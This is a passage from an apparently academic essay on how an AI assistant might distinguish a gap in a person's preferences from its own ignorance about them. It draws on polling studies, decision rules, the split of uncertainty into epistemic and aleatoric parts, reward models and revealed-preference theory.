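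Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, describe the general problem. On the *ontic* reading, the whole set is the true state of the thing described. For example, the set of languages a person speaks might be English, French and Spanish, and the person speaks all three. On the *epistemic* reading, one member of the set is true and we don't know which. For example, you might give a range of years for a president's birth if you don't know the exact year.

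The two readings call for different calculations. If a survey records which languages people speak, you can find the exact share who speak English by adding up every group whose languages include English. If a survey records each person's height only as a range, you usually can't find the exact share of people taller than 180 cm. It is at least the share whose whole range is above 180 cm, and at most the share whose range reaches above 180 cm.

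New information also has different effects depending on what the set represents. Suppose a person's set contains parties X, Y and Z. If the set lists the parties that might get the person's single vote, learning that Z is ruled out leaves X and Y. If the set lists the parties the person is considering, restricting attention to people who have ruled out Z removes this person altogether.

Cailloux and Destercke's example of an unbeaten option, described earlier with three flats, shows how much can depend on the reading. If the person has a hidden ranking without ties, the unbeaten option, a, must beat both b and c. If the person's preferences may have gaps, there are 19 possible patterns of strict preference among the three options. Option a is unbeaten in ten of them, but it beats both b and c in only three of those ten. In another of the ten, the person has no preference between any of the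 options.

An assistant that allowed for gaps would therefore have to ask about a and b directly and accept "neither" as an answer. This is why Cailloux and Destercke think the choice of reading can strongly affect how researchers collect information.

### Undecided voters in Germany

Election polls usually make undecided people name one party or drop out. For *Towards a Paradigmatic Shift in Pre-Election Polling Adequately Including Still Undecided Voters*, Kreiss and Augustin (2021) worked with the polling company Civey before the 2021 German federal election to let respondents list every party they were still considering. Two months before the election, 1,311 of 5,076 respondents were undecided. The number fell to 837 of 5,001 a month before and 533 of 4,730 in the last week.

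Suppose a voter tells a pollster that she is considering the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens. Her list fully describes her position that day, because she has not settled on one party, but it leaves open which of the two she will eventually vote for.

Kreiss and Augustin used the lists in both ways. To study people's positions, they treated each common combination of parties as its own category. People over 65 were much less likely to be torn between the SPD and the Greens than to have settled on either party, so this group was not simply a mixture of the two parties' supporters.

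To forecast the election, they calculated lower and upper bounds on each party's share of the seats. They counted only the people who had settled on a party for its lower bound, and everyone who had not ruled it out for its upper bound. The bounds for the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, were 7.8% and 13.8%. The conventional method, which leaves out undecided people, gave 8.8%. The range narrowed to between 9% and 12.3% when they assumed that between 20% and 80% of the people considering a party would end up choosing it. *Towards Improving Electoral Forecasting by Including Undecided Voters and Interval-valued Prior Knowledge* (Kreiss, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2021) develops more flexible ways to narrow such bounds with prior information about how undecided people eventually vote.

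Plass, Fink and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Modelling in Surveys without Neglecting "The Undecided"*, applied both readings to a survey from before the 2013 election. About 6% of the 1,196 respondents they analysed were undecided between at least the SPD and the Greens, which is an exact share of the sample. Read as evidence about future votes, the same data put the Christian Democrats between 41% and 48%, and a coalition of the SPD and the Greens between 36% and 45%. Someone undecided between only those two parties would add to the coalition's total either way, so her indecision didn't add uncertainty about that total. One weakness is that the survey didn't ask these respondents which parties they were choosing between. Plass and colleagues inferred this from how certain people were and how they rated each party. One respondent was fairly certain to vote for the SPD but rated the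 Left party equally highly, so they counted that respondent as undecided.

Neither election study shows that undecided voters had gaps in their preferences. Some may have been like unsure Maya and still needed to read a manifesto or watch a debate. The fall in undecided voters before the 2021 election doesn't show that they had hidden preferences all along, either. Each poll used a separate sample, and people who decide close to a deadline may be forming a preference for the first time.

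The studies also show that the right reading depends on what you want to know. A voter who never forms a preference may still vote for one party, so a forecaster can treat each party on her list as a possible vote. Similarly, an assistant predicting which lease Maya will sign can treat both flats as possible choices even if she has a gap in her preferences between them. Her signature still wouldn't show that she had preferred that flat.

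Kreiss and Augustin (2023), in *Consideration Set Sampling to Analyze Undecided Respondents*, treat being torn between two parties as unrelated to being torn between those two and a third. Sets of utility functions are different because it matters whether one set contains another. If Maya stopped accepting the weights from 0.4 to 0.52, the smaller set would give her a preference for flat A.

### Ways of writing the difference down

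Some formal methods build in one reading. *Outranking methods*, which compare options on several criteria, can leave two options incomparable even when the modeller knows everything about the person. In Cailloux and Destercke's simplified version, one option is at least as good as another if enough criteria favour it and it isn't far worse on any of them. Suppose that for Maya one criterion in favour is enough, unless the option is four or more points behind on the other. Flat A is five points behind on nearness and flat B is five points behind on cost, so neither is at least as good as the other. More data about Maya would not change this, because the rule already describes her preferences completely.

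*Robust ordinal regression* starts from every model that fits what a person has said. One option is "necessarily preferred" to another if all these models rank it higher. In Cailloux and Destercke's example, someone prefers an option scoring (0, 0, 2) to one scoring (0, 4, 0). If a score that two options share never affects how they compare, she must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). Her answer does not settle whether she prefers (1, 1, 1) to (0, 2, 2), but further answers might. An unranked pair here normally means that information is missing, but it may not if some of the candidate models themselves allow incomparability, as Cailloux and Destercke note they can.

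The decision theorists Alexis Tsoukiàs and Philippe Vincke separated the cases with a logic that has four truth values. The claim that A is at least as good as B can be true, false, unknown or contradictory. It is unknown when there is no information for or against it, and contradictory when there are good reasons on both sides. The claim would be unknown for an assistant that had never heard of either flat, and contradictory for one that knew A was much cheaper but much further from Maya's mother. But reasons on both sides don't prove a gap, since settled Maya has them too and still prefers A.

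A *CP-net* records preferences that hold when everything else is equal. These preferences may depend on other features, such as wanting red wine with meat but white with fish. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why outcomes can be incomparable in such a network. The person may have said nothing about some feature, or may have stated a preference on every feature but not on how they combine. The paper separates these cases using a diagram in which arrows point from worse outcomes to better ones. Two outcomes are *strongly incomparable* if they are in unconnected parts of the diagram, and *weakly incomparable* if they are connected but no path of arrows leads from either one to the other.

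Suppose Maya has said only that, other things equal, she prefers a cheaper flat and a nearer one. A cheap, distant flat and an expensive, near one are weakly incomparable, because both are worse than a cheap, near flat but her stated preferences don't rank either above the other. If one of the two also has a balcony, and she has never mentioned balconies, they are strongly incomparable.

Calegari and colleagues think weak incomparability is easier to fix, because the person already has all the information about the features and can add a dependency between them. If Maya's preferences are settled, she can do this by explaining how she trades money against nearness. She can't if her preferences have a gap, even though she has just as much information. Their distinction therefore helps an assistant find features it has not asked about, but not gaps in a person's preferences.

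### What the decision rule adds

A set of utility functions determines what an assistant should do only when combined with a rule for using it. Let A+ be flat A after a rent cut that raises its cost score from 8 to 8.5, and keep the range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Rule | A against B | A+ against B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the weights | tie, 5.5 each | A+ wins, 5.75 to 5.5 |
| Compare the worst cases | tie, 5 each | A+ wins, 5.2 to 5 |
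| Require unanimity | unranked | unranked |

An assistant that averages will act as if Maya were indifferent and let a small bonus decide, even if she has a gap. An assistant that requires unanimity will leave A+ and B unranked, even if it is serving settled Maya, who prefers A to B before the rent cut. If we applied the small-improvement test to the assistants, we would learn which rule each one follows but nothing about Maya, because an assistant that ignores a bonus may just know too little about her.

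The result of averaging also depends on how you describe the possibilities. Couso and Dubois raise this objection to Pierre-Simon Laplace's proposal to treat all the possibilities in a set as equally likely. Maya's weight on cost is between 0.4 and 0.6 exactly when the ratio of that weight to her weight on nearness is between two thirds and one and a half. If the assistant treats every such ratio as equally likely, the average weight on cost is about 0.513, and flat A wins by about 5.57 to 5.43. If the assistant instead treats every ratio of nearness to cost as equally likely, flat B wins by the same margin, even though the assistant has learned nothing new about Maya.

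Unanimity avoids this because it uses only the range, not how likely each part of it is. It also gives the same result on both readings. Schollmeyer (2019), in *A Short Note on the Equivalence of the Ontic and the Epistemic*, proves something similar for data in which each observation is a range, such as an income bracket. Tests of such data for stochastic dominance give exactly the same results on both readings. Someone who only wants to know which option dominates can therefore ignore the difference. But the difference matters to an assistant deciding whether to ask Maya another question, because a question might help if she has a single weight but won't uncover one if she has a gap.

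With more than two options, even people who accept unanimity can disagree about which ones to rule out. *Maximality*, which Walley championed, keeps an option unless another is unanimously preferred to it. Levi's *E-admissibility* keeps an option only if it is best according to at least one member of the set. Both rules were made for sets of probabilities, but they also work for sets of weights.

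Suppose flat D scores 5.4 on both cost and nearness, so it is worth 5.4 at every weight. It beats A at a weight of 0.4 and B at a weight of 0.6, so maximality (Walley's rule) permits it. But the better of A and B is always worth at least 5.5, so D is never the best option and E-admissibility (Levi's rule) excludes it. If Maya has a single unknown weight, D is certainly not her favourite. It might still be a reasonable compromise for an assistant that can't ask her, because the wrong choice between A and B could leave her a full point worse off, while D would leave her at most 0.6 worse off. If Maya has a gap, she has no preference between D and either of the others, even though every weight she accepts makes one of them better than D, so she could choose D under Walley's rule but not under Levi's.

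### A probability distribution over sets

Couso and Dubois note that someone with incomplete information about an ontic set needs an epistemic set of ontic sets. For example, you might know that a colleague speaks either both French and Spanish, or only English. An assistant can describe Maya's preferences the same way, with a probability for each possibility.

Suppose the assistant gives a 70% probability to Maya having the single weight 0.6 and a 30% probability to her accepting the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The probabilities describe the assistant's ignorance, and each set describes preferences Maya might have. The assistant therefore gives a 70% chance that she prefers flat A and a 30% chance that she has a gap. In machine-learning terms, its uncertainty about which set is right is epistemic, because more data could reduce it, but the width of the interval does not represent uncertainty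 on the assistant's part.

Reducing this model to one layer would lose information. If the assistant replaced the interval with its midpoint and averaged, it would get a weight of 0.57 and value A at 5.85 and B at 5.15. An assistant that was certain of a weight of 0.57 would get the same numbers, so the result would not show that Maya might have a gap. If the assistant instead merged the two sets, it would keep only the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and lose the 70% chance that she prefers A.

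The model also works only if its designers say what the interval means, because the same numbers can lead to different conclusions. Keeping the numbers from before, suppose a friend tells the assistant that Maya's weight is exactly 0.6, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the friend knows. If the friend doesn't know, the assistant keeps its earlier belief that Maya has a single weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Couso and Dubois describe Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, which handles unreliable witnesses like this.

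| What the interval describes | Chance that Maya prefers A | Chance that she has a gap |
|---|---|---|
| The weights she accepts | 70% | 30% |
| Candidates for her single weight | between 70% and 100% | 0% |

For unsure Maya, an assistant would do better to record a weight of 0.6 if her mother recovers well and 0.4 if she doesn't than to record the set containing 0.4 and 0.6. Under unanimity, that set gives the same verdicts as Maya with a gap. With the conditional entry, the assistant would know that the surgeon's news could settle the choice. It could also give this entry its own probability alongside the others, and change these probabilities when Maya answers a question, without assuming that she must have a single weight.

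## Do standard measures of machine uncertainty separate the two?

An assistant could tell its own ignorance from a gap in Maya's preferences if it recorded what it doesn't know about her separately from what she has left open. Machine-learning researchers already make a seemingly similar division. They separate a model's *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data would reduce, from its *aleatoric uncertainty*, which they attribute to randomness in the data and which more data of the same kind would not reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) links the growing interest in this division to practical uses of machine learning and their safety requirements. The division may not match the one between ignorance and a gap, even though epistemic uncertainty resembles the assistant's ignorance and aleatoric uncertainty resembles a gap.

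### How researchers compute the split

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If a model gives a probability *p* to the answer "flat A" and 1 − *p* to "flat B", the entropy of its prediction in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This equals 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. To split the entropy, researchers train several models for the same task, which together form an *ensemble*, and average their predictions. Then:

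total entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the models + their disagreement.

Suppose two models predict whether Maya will name flat A when someone asks her to choose between flats A and B. The average entropy of their predictions counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between them counts as epistemic uncertainty.

| Chance of "flat A" in each model | Total entropy | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Disagreement (epistemic) |
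|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average prediction is 50% in every row, so the total uncertainty is always 1 bit. When both models predict 50%, their predictions match, and each treats her answer as a coin toss. When one predicts 100% and the other 0%, at least one is wrong, so more data might correct it.

### Where would a gap go?

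Suppose Maya has a preferential gap between the flats, and we ask her a hundred times to pick one, without letting her answer "neither". If she tosses a coin each time, a well-trained ensemble will give each flat a 50% probability and classify all of its uncertainty as aleatoric. If she always names whichever flat is listed first, the ensemble will soon predict her answers perfectly and report no uncertainty. Her gap is the same in both cases, but the measures describe how predictable her answers are, which depends on how she picks when she has no preference.

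A gap isn't epistemic uncertainty either, because asking her another hundred questions would not uncover a preference. Even an assistant that knew about the gap might not be able to guess which flat she would name.

We therefore can't infer much about Maya from a prediction of 50%. She may be indifferent, prefer flat A but answer too carelessly for it to show, or have a gap and pick at random. The models may also have had too little data to favour either flat. Wang makes a similar objection to *policy entropy*, which measures how evenly an AI agent spreads its probabilities over possible actions, and to *perplexity*, a related measure for language models. Both can be high because the options are equal or because the agent is uncertain, so a high value doesn't identify a hard choice. Splitting the entropy helps only when the models lack data and happen to disagree. It can't separate indifference,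 carelessness and a gap when both models predict 50%, as they can in all three cases.

Models trained on people's comparisons have the same difficulty. A *reward model* gives each option a score *r*, and the most common kind, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the chance that someone chooses A over B at 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). The chance is 50% only if the scores are equal, so the model represents every even split as a tie. *RewardUQ* (2026) states that this set-up assumes one fixed reward function, from which people's answers depart at random. All the aleatoric uncertainty is in the answers, and any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic by assumption, so the model cannot represent a reward that the person has left open.

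Some newer reward models predict a spread as well as an average score for each option, and the spread looks like a better place to represent a gap in the principal's preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both the average and the spread. If A's average score is 1, B's is 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, people should choose A about 76% of the time. The same is true if the averages are 10 and 0 and both standard deviations are 10. The paper solves this by adding two labels to each option, which record whether it is better than a low threshold and whether it is better than a high one. If the thresholds are 4 and 6 and an option passes them 84% and 16% of the time, its average score is 5 and its standard deviation is about 1. If it passes them 69% and 31% of the time, the average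 is still 5 but the standard deviation is about 2.

A separate spread for each option still can't represent Maya's gap. At the weights she accepts, flat A is worth between 5 and 6. The same flat at a slightly higher rent, with a cost score of 7.9, is worth between 4.96 and 5.94. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so a model that treated them as independent would give only about a 55% chance that she chooses the lower rent. Yet she prefers the lower rent at every weight, because changing the weight moves both values together. To represent a gap, a model has to record each option's value at each weight.

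### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

Wang argues that current AI agents have an *Identification Problem*, meaning that they cannot recognise incommensurable options. The argument is about agents that optimise for several objectives, which they can do in two basic ways.

One way to handle several objectives is to add them up, as the planner of a self-driving car typically does. It gives weights to safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the route with the best total. This total is a single utility function, so the planner never treats two routes as incomparable. Wang says that engineers tune these weights for practical reasons and don't claim that they express a defensible view about how to share out risk.

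The other way is to find the *Pareto front*, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Researchers who compared rules for allocating donor livers did this by plotting total deaths against regional differences in access and the distance each organ travelled. They left policymakers to choose among the rules on the front.

If Maya must choose between flats A and B, both are on the Pareto front, since A is cheaper and B is nearer. The same is true for settled Maya, who prefers A, for someone who is indifferent, and for Maya with a gap, because the front depends only on the flats' scores. Adding flat C, which is better than A on both criteria, removes A from the front. B stays because it is nearer than C, even though Maya with a gap prefers C to B at every weight she accepts. In Wang's starker example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece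 of cake can both be Pareto optimal.

### An ensemble that has to agree

As a remedy, Wang proposes giving an agent several reward models, each with a slightly different set of permissible weights, and letting it prefer an option only if every model scores that option higher. If all the models score two options equally, the agent is indifferent, and if they conflict, the choice is hard. Wang takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person's conflicting permissible rankings to the members of a jury.

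An ensemble with the weights 0.4 and 0.6 reproduces the preferences of Maya with a gap, so it passes the small-improvement test, unlike an agent with a single weight. Wang presents this as a conceptual exploration and does not test whether it works in practice.

Such an ensemble almost never reports indifference. Wang says it would do so for identical options. With two criteria and two different weights, it would do so only for options with identical scores. Suppose a landlord offers Maya a flat that scores 0.1 more than A on cost and 0.1 less on nearness. One model rates it 0.02 above A and the other rates it 0.02 below, so the agent would classify this trivial difference as a hard choice. A designer could treat very small conflicts as ties, but would then have to choose a threshold.

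More seriously, the models' weights, like any set of utility functions, can represent either a gap in Maya's preferences or ignorance about them. If engineers trained each model on a different sample of her past choices, the weights might range from 0.4 to 0.6 only because the samples were small.

Wang recognises the resemblance and contrasts the proposal with *robust optimisation*, a family of methods for finding decisions that perform well across a range of possible weights. A designer using robust optimisation assumes that a correct set of weights exists, whereas a designer using Wang's ensemble assumes that none does, even without any uncertainty. This contrast doesn't give the agent a way to discover which assumption is true of Maya.

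### Does disagreement shrink as data grow?

Collecting more data may not reveal whether Maya has a single weight or a gap. If she has a single weight, the models should converge on it. If she has a gap, they might continue to disagree, but they can also converge.

Suppose we initially consider two models, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, equally credible. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.6 model gives a 73% chance that Maya names flat A, and the 0.4 model gives 27%. Each time she names A, the odds in favour of the 0.6 model increase by a factor of 2.7, and each time she names B, they fall by the same factor. If she really has a weight of 0.6 and answers as the formula predicts, the evidence for the 0.6 model soon becomes overwhelming.

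Suppose she has a gap and tosses a coin for each choice. In more than a third of runs of a hundred fair tosses, one side comes up at least 55 times. If she names A 55 times and B 45 times, the odds in favour of the 0.6 model rise to about 22,000 to 1. That leaves almost no disagreement in the ensemble, which then reports a preference produced by the coin tosses.

Adding a model with a weight of 0.5 corrects this mistake but introduces another. After the same hundred answers, the new model is about 1,100 times as credible as the 0.6 model. The ensemble converges on indifference, and an assistant that relied on it would choose based on a small rent cut. More answers about this pair would only make the ensemble more confident, because a principal who tosses a coin out of indifference produces the same data as one who tosses a coin because they can't compare the options.

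Disagreement can also persist when there is a definite preference to find. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a hidden fact determines the answers to one kind of question, but all the training data come from another kind, whose answers are random. Similarly, an assistant might watch Maya pick between train seats thousands of times without learning how she weighs money against family, though one question about flats could reveal it. The standard measure counts this uncertainty as epistemic, but more of the same data would not reduce it. Young uses the case to prove that this measure conflicts with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove.

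Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove. This distinction is useful when Maya is unsure, since phoning the surgeon might help even though asking her again would not. The scheme still has no place for a gap, because nobody has a fact that would settle the question and her answers need not be random.

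The disagreement between real neural networks may not track the epistemic uncertainty it is meant to measure. In one of Young's experiments, the true value was 0.368 nats (the 0.53 bits in the middle row of the first table). In ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats late in training, although the networks had learned nothing about the hidden fact. Without that fact, the best prediction was 50%, and every network learned to make it, so their shared ignorance looked exactly like randomness in the data. In another experiment, with linear models that had more parameters than data points, the disagreement depended on how widely the engineers had spread the models' random starting values.

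If epistemic uncertainty clearly falls as data accumulate, the data are informative. Young proves that when the data can never bear on the hidden fact, the true epistemic uncertainty cannot fall, and it may rise. A test based on this result gave the right answer in all 20 trials, ten with informative data and ten without. Uncertainty that appears level does not show that the data are uninformative, because it may be falling slowly. The test also requires a reliable measure of epistemic uncertainty. Young could calculate it because the possible mechanisms were known in advance. An assistant could rarely do so for Maya, and even if it could, level uncertainty would not show that she had a gap.

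### Are there only two kinds of uncertainty?

Other researchers share Young's view that two categories are too few. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have only two words for the many concepts they need to define, and that different people use those words differently. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, calls the division too crude for these models. For example, a request for a story has many equally valid responses.

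Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on what the modeller includes. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which we usually consider random but could predict better if we knew the coin's exact physical state. Similarly, someone who knew enough about Maya's habits or her brain might predict which flat she names when she has a gap. The uncertainty about her answer would then be epistemic, even though she would still have no preference.

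*Position* (2026), a paper calling for fuller representations of uncertainty, collects results from several groups in which aleatoric measures were better than epistemic ones at recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. One would expect the opposite, since those are the inputs a model knows least about. The paper also notes that researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as whatever remains once they have accounted for the aleatoric part. On that definition, an assistant that mismeasured the randomness in Maya's answers would also misjudge its own ignorance.

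### Questions with several right answers

Wang accepts that the argument about optimisers may not apply directly to large language models, which can discuss a choice and call it hard. A model might in theory learn to predict which options people find incommensurable, though Wang doubts that developers could get suitable training data. Most experiments so far have addressed the easier problem of whether uncertainty measures can tell a question with several acceptable answers from one the model can't answer.

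In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove that no calculation that uses only a model's prediction can separate questions with several right answers from questions the model can't answer. Suppose a model gives three answers a one-third chance each. If the question is to name one component of the fire triangle, and the answers are heat, fuel and oxygen, the prediction is almost perfect. If the question is which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, and the answers are insulin, cortisol and dopamine, the model doesn't know. The two predictions have the same entropy.

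Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one model is certain the answer is heat, another is certain it is fuel, and a third is certain it is oxygen. The models disagree as much as they can, but the average of their predictions is almost exactly right.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions for which they knew how likely each acceptable answer should be. They adapted two existing datasets, with 468 and 2,553 questions, and estimated the probabilities from how often Wikipedia stated each fact. They defined a model's true ignorance as the distance between these probabilities and its own. They then scored each measure by how often it was higher for whichever of two questions the model was more ignorant about. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the range of scores across six language models, or across ensembles of three.

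| Measure | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several answers (468 questions) | Several answers (2,553 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Many measures did worse than guessing on the most ambiguous questions. The language models were small by current standards, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A larger model would know more of the answers, but the proof holds for models of any size. The probabilities are more open to doubt, since Wikipedia may mention one drug more often than another for reasons unrelated to which is the better answer.

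*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) criticises methods that judge how ambiguous a question is by the variety of a model's answers, because the variety also reflects what the model doesn't know. It proposes measuring uncertainty over the possible interpretations of the question instead. For example, "Who won the championship in 2024?" has many interpretations, one for each sport and league, whether or not the model knows any of the winners. This method detected ambiguity better and with less computation. It would not detect Maya's gap, because the question "Do you prefer flat A or flat B?" is clear.

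Labels from people can also provide the missing information. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that models' errors were easier to predict from their uncertainty when the predictor also knew how ambiguous each question was, but training the predictor required questions already labelled for ambiguity. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a model's aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.785 with disagreement between human annotators with labels for that disagreement in its training data, and 0.523 without them. By analogy, an assistant could learn to recognise gaps more easily from examples people had labelled as gaps, but such examples are scarce.

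### Can models predict where people disagree?

Unlike a question of fact, a question of preference may have no answer that is right for everyone. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of paired chatbot answers, with each pair judged by several people. After excluding pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of one collection and 24% of the other. Carelessness explained few of the disagreements. Some people wanted more detail, some disliked the formatting, and others had interpreted a vague request differently.

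Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models could identify the pairs that divided people. They treated a small difference between two scores as a sign of division and measured how often a divisive pair ranked above one on which people agreed. Chance is again 0.5. Models that gave each answer a single score got 0.40 to 0.49, and training them on every annotator's judgement instead of the majority's did not help. Models that predicted a distribution of scores did better than chance, at 0.55 to 0.65, but still failed to detect many divisive pairs.

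Language models acting as judges did not treat divisive pairs differently either. In the larger dataset, a judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the divisive pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. The judges also gave lower scores to answers that asked the user to clarify a vague request (6.9 out of 10 on average) than to answers that covered several interpretations (8.5). Training an assistant on these scores would discourage it from asking Maya to clarify her requests.

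Asking a model directly how people would divide gives mixed results. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this with models of 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement about chatbot answers was only 0.23. On the items that divided people most, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Ordinary models did improve when asked to reason step by step. In a small sample, Ni and colleagues noticed that the models trained to reason usually assumed everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, which may explain their poor results.

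Ni and colleagues also distinguish predicting disagreement from being *calibrated*, which means having the right degree of confidence in one's own answers. If 60% of people choose one label, a model can be fully and correctly confident that the majority chose it. Taking that confidence as a sign of consensus would overlook the other 40%.

Two more recent studies found similarities between models' hesitation and people's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that when prompts were reworded, several models changed their answers more often on texts that human coders disagreed about, though Mistral's model did the opposite. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "Unknown/Hard to Say", and tended to do so on the same aspects of legal reasoning as human annotators. For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model gave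 this answer while a person took a side. The answer's wording combines the two things an assistant needs to separate, since "unknown" suggests ignorance and "hard to say" might describe incomparability.

Even perfect predictions of disagreement between people would not identify gaps in their preferences. People can divide evenly over two answers because half firmly prefer the short one and half the long one, with no gap in anyone's preferences. They can also all name the same flat because it came first on the list, although none of them had a preference. An assistant can at most treat what it learns about a crowd as a reason to check whether Maya is torn.

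### Rewarding honest imprecision

Perhaps a learner could report how imprecise its beliefs are, if its training rewarded honest reports. Statisticians know how to reward honesty when the beliefs are exact probabilities. Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability *r* of rain receives a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if it rains and *r*² if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p*, the expected penalty is (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when the forecaster honestly reports *p*.

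The method fails for a forecaster who believes only that the chance is between 50% and 70%. A report of 55% has a lower expected penalty than 65% if the true chance is 50%, and a higher one if it is 70%. Under the unanimity rule, the forecaster has no preference between the two reports. Letting the forecaster report a range doesn't solve the problem, because several earlier theorems show that no fixed scoring rule can always make an honest range the best report.

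Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, get around these theorems by involving the person who will use the forecast. That person needs a rule for turning a range into a decision, such as taking the average or preparing for the worst case, and can tell the forecaster about it. But if a forecaster whose range is 50% to 70% knows that the user will take the average, they can report exactly 60% and score just as well. Singh and colleagues therefore have the user reveal only how likely each rule is, then score the forecast using a rule drawn at random. They prove that this can make an honest range the uniquely best report. For example, suppose the user is equally likely to use the bottom or the top of the reported range, and the forecaster evaluates each case using the same end of their own range. Their best report is then exactly 50% to 70%.

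An assistant trained this way could have a reason to report "between 0.4 and 0.6" instead of inventing an exact figure. The range would not show whose imprecision it reflected. Singh and colleagues intend their method to cover truly imprecise beliefs, conflicting sources of data and even groups of forecasters who each have an exact opinion. The method also needs an outcome to score, such as whether it rains. Maya's signature on a lease is an outcome too, but scoring an assistant on it would reward honesty only about which flat she might sign for.

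## What do people's choices reveal about gaps in their preferences?

An assistant can learn little from one signed lease, since any of the three Mayas might sign for flat A. Economists have looked for better evidence by comparing what the same person chooses from several *menus*, or sets of available options, and by running experiments in which people may put off choosing.

### Choosing from several menus

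Suppose we could watch Maya choose many times from each menu and note every option she ever takes. The usual test of whether her preferences are complete is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If she sometimes takes y from a menu that includes x, and she ever takes x from another menu that includes y, the axiom requires that she sometimes take x from the first menu too. This is because x seems to be at least as good as y, and y is good enough to take from the first menu.

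In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) weakened this axiom to allow for gaps. The weaker axiom requires Maya to sometimes take x from a menu only if, for each option she takes from that menu, she has taken x when that option was available. So she can have taken x when one of those options was available and still never take it from this menu, because she has never taken it when another of them was available.

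An example with three flats shows the difference. Let A+ be flat A with a slightly lower rent, and suppose Maya picks haphazardly whenever she has no preference.

| Menu | Gap between A and B | Indifferent between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | sometimes A, sometimes B | sometimes A, sometimes B |
| A+ and A | always A+ | always A+ |
| A+ and B | sometimes A+, sometimes B | always A+ |
| A+, A and B | sometimes A+, sometimes B | always A+ |

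The two columns match for choices between A and B alone, but the menus with A+ distinguish them. The choices in the middle column violate the usual axiom, because Maya sometimes takes A when B is available, yet from the full menu she sometimes takes B but never A. They satisfy Eliaz and Ok's version, because she never takes A when she could have A+.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) give an example with this structure in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*. They explain the criterion behind it, that equally good options should compare in the same way with every third option. This is the small-improvement test, using choices as evidence.

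The criterion works only if a person has some strict preferences. If Maya had gaps between all the flats on offer, she would sometimes take each of them, and the criterion would classify her as indifferent between them all. Eliaz and Ok therefore assume that every gap can be detected by comparing both options with some third option. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, counts the patterns of preference that meet this condition. Among patterns that contain both a gap and an indifference, none meet it when there are three options, and 54 of 85 meet it when there are four.

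Gerasimou also points out that choices fitting the criterion can show that someone isn't indifferent between two options, but not that she is. If we redescribed all her indifferences as gaps, the theory would predict exactly the same choices.

Even the pattern in the middle column doesn't prove a gap. An unsure Maya could produce it while she waits for the surgeon to ring, and so could someone with an exact weight who doesn't notice small differences, which Ok and Tserenjigmid's framework allows for. Suppose Maya's weight on cost is exactly 0.49 and she can't notice differences smaller than 0.2. Flat A is worth 5.45 to her, B is worth 5.55, and A+, with a cost score of 8.5, is worth about 5.7. She notices that A+ is better than A, but she can't tell either of them from B. A larger rent cut would show that she has no gap, because she would always choose A over B once A's cost score reached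 8.7. If she had a gap, she would still have no preference at a score of 10.

### When people answer differently each time

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky choice again, and that researchers often interpret this as evidence against stable, complete preferences. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider that a person may choose differently because they are indifferent between the options, because they can't compare them, or because they have a favourite but occasionally try something else.

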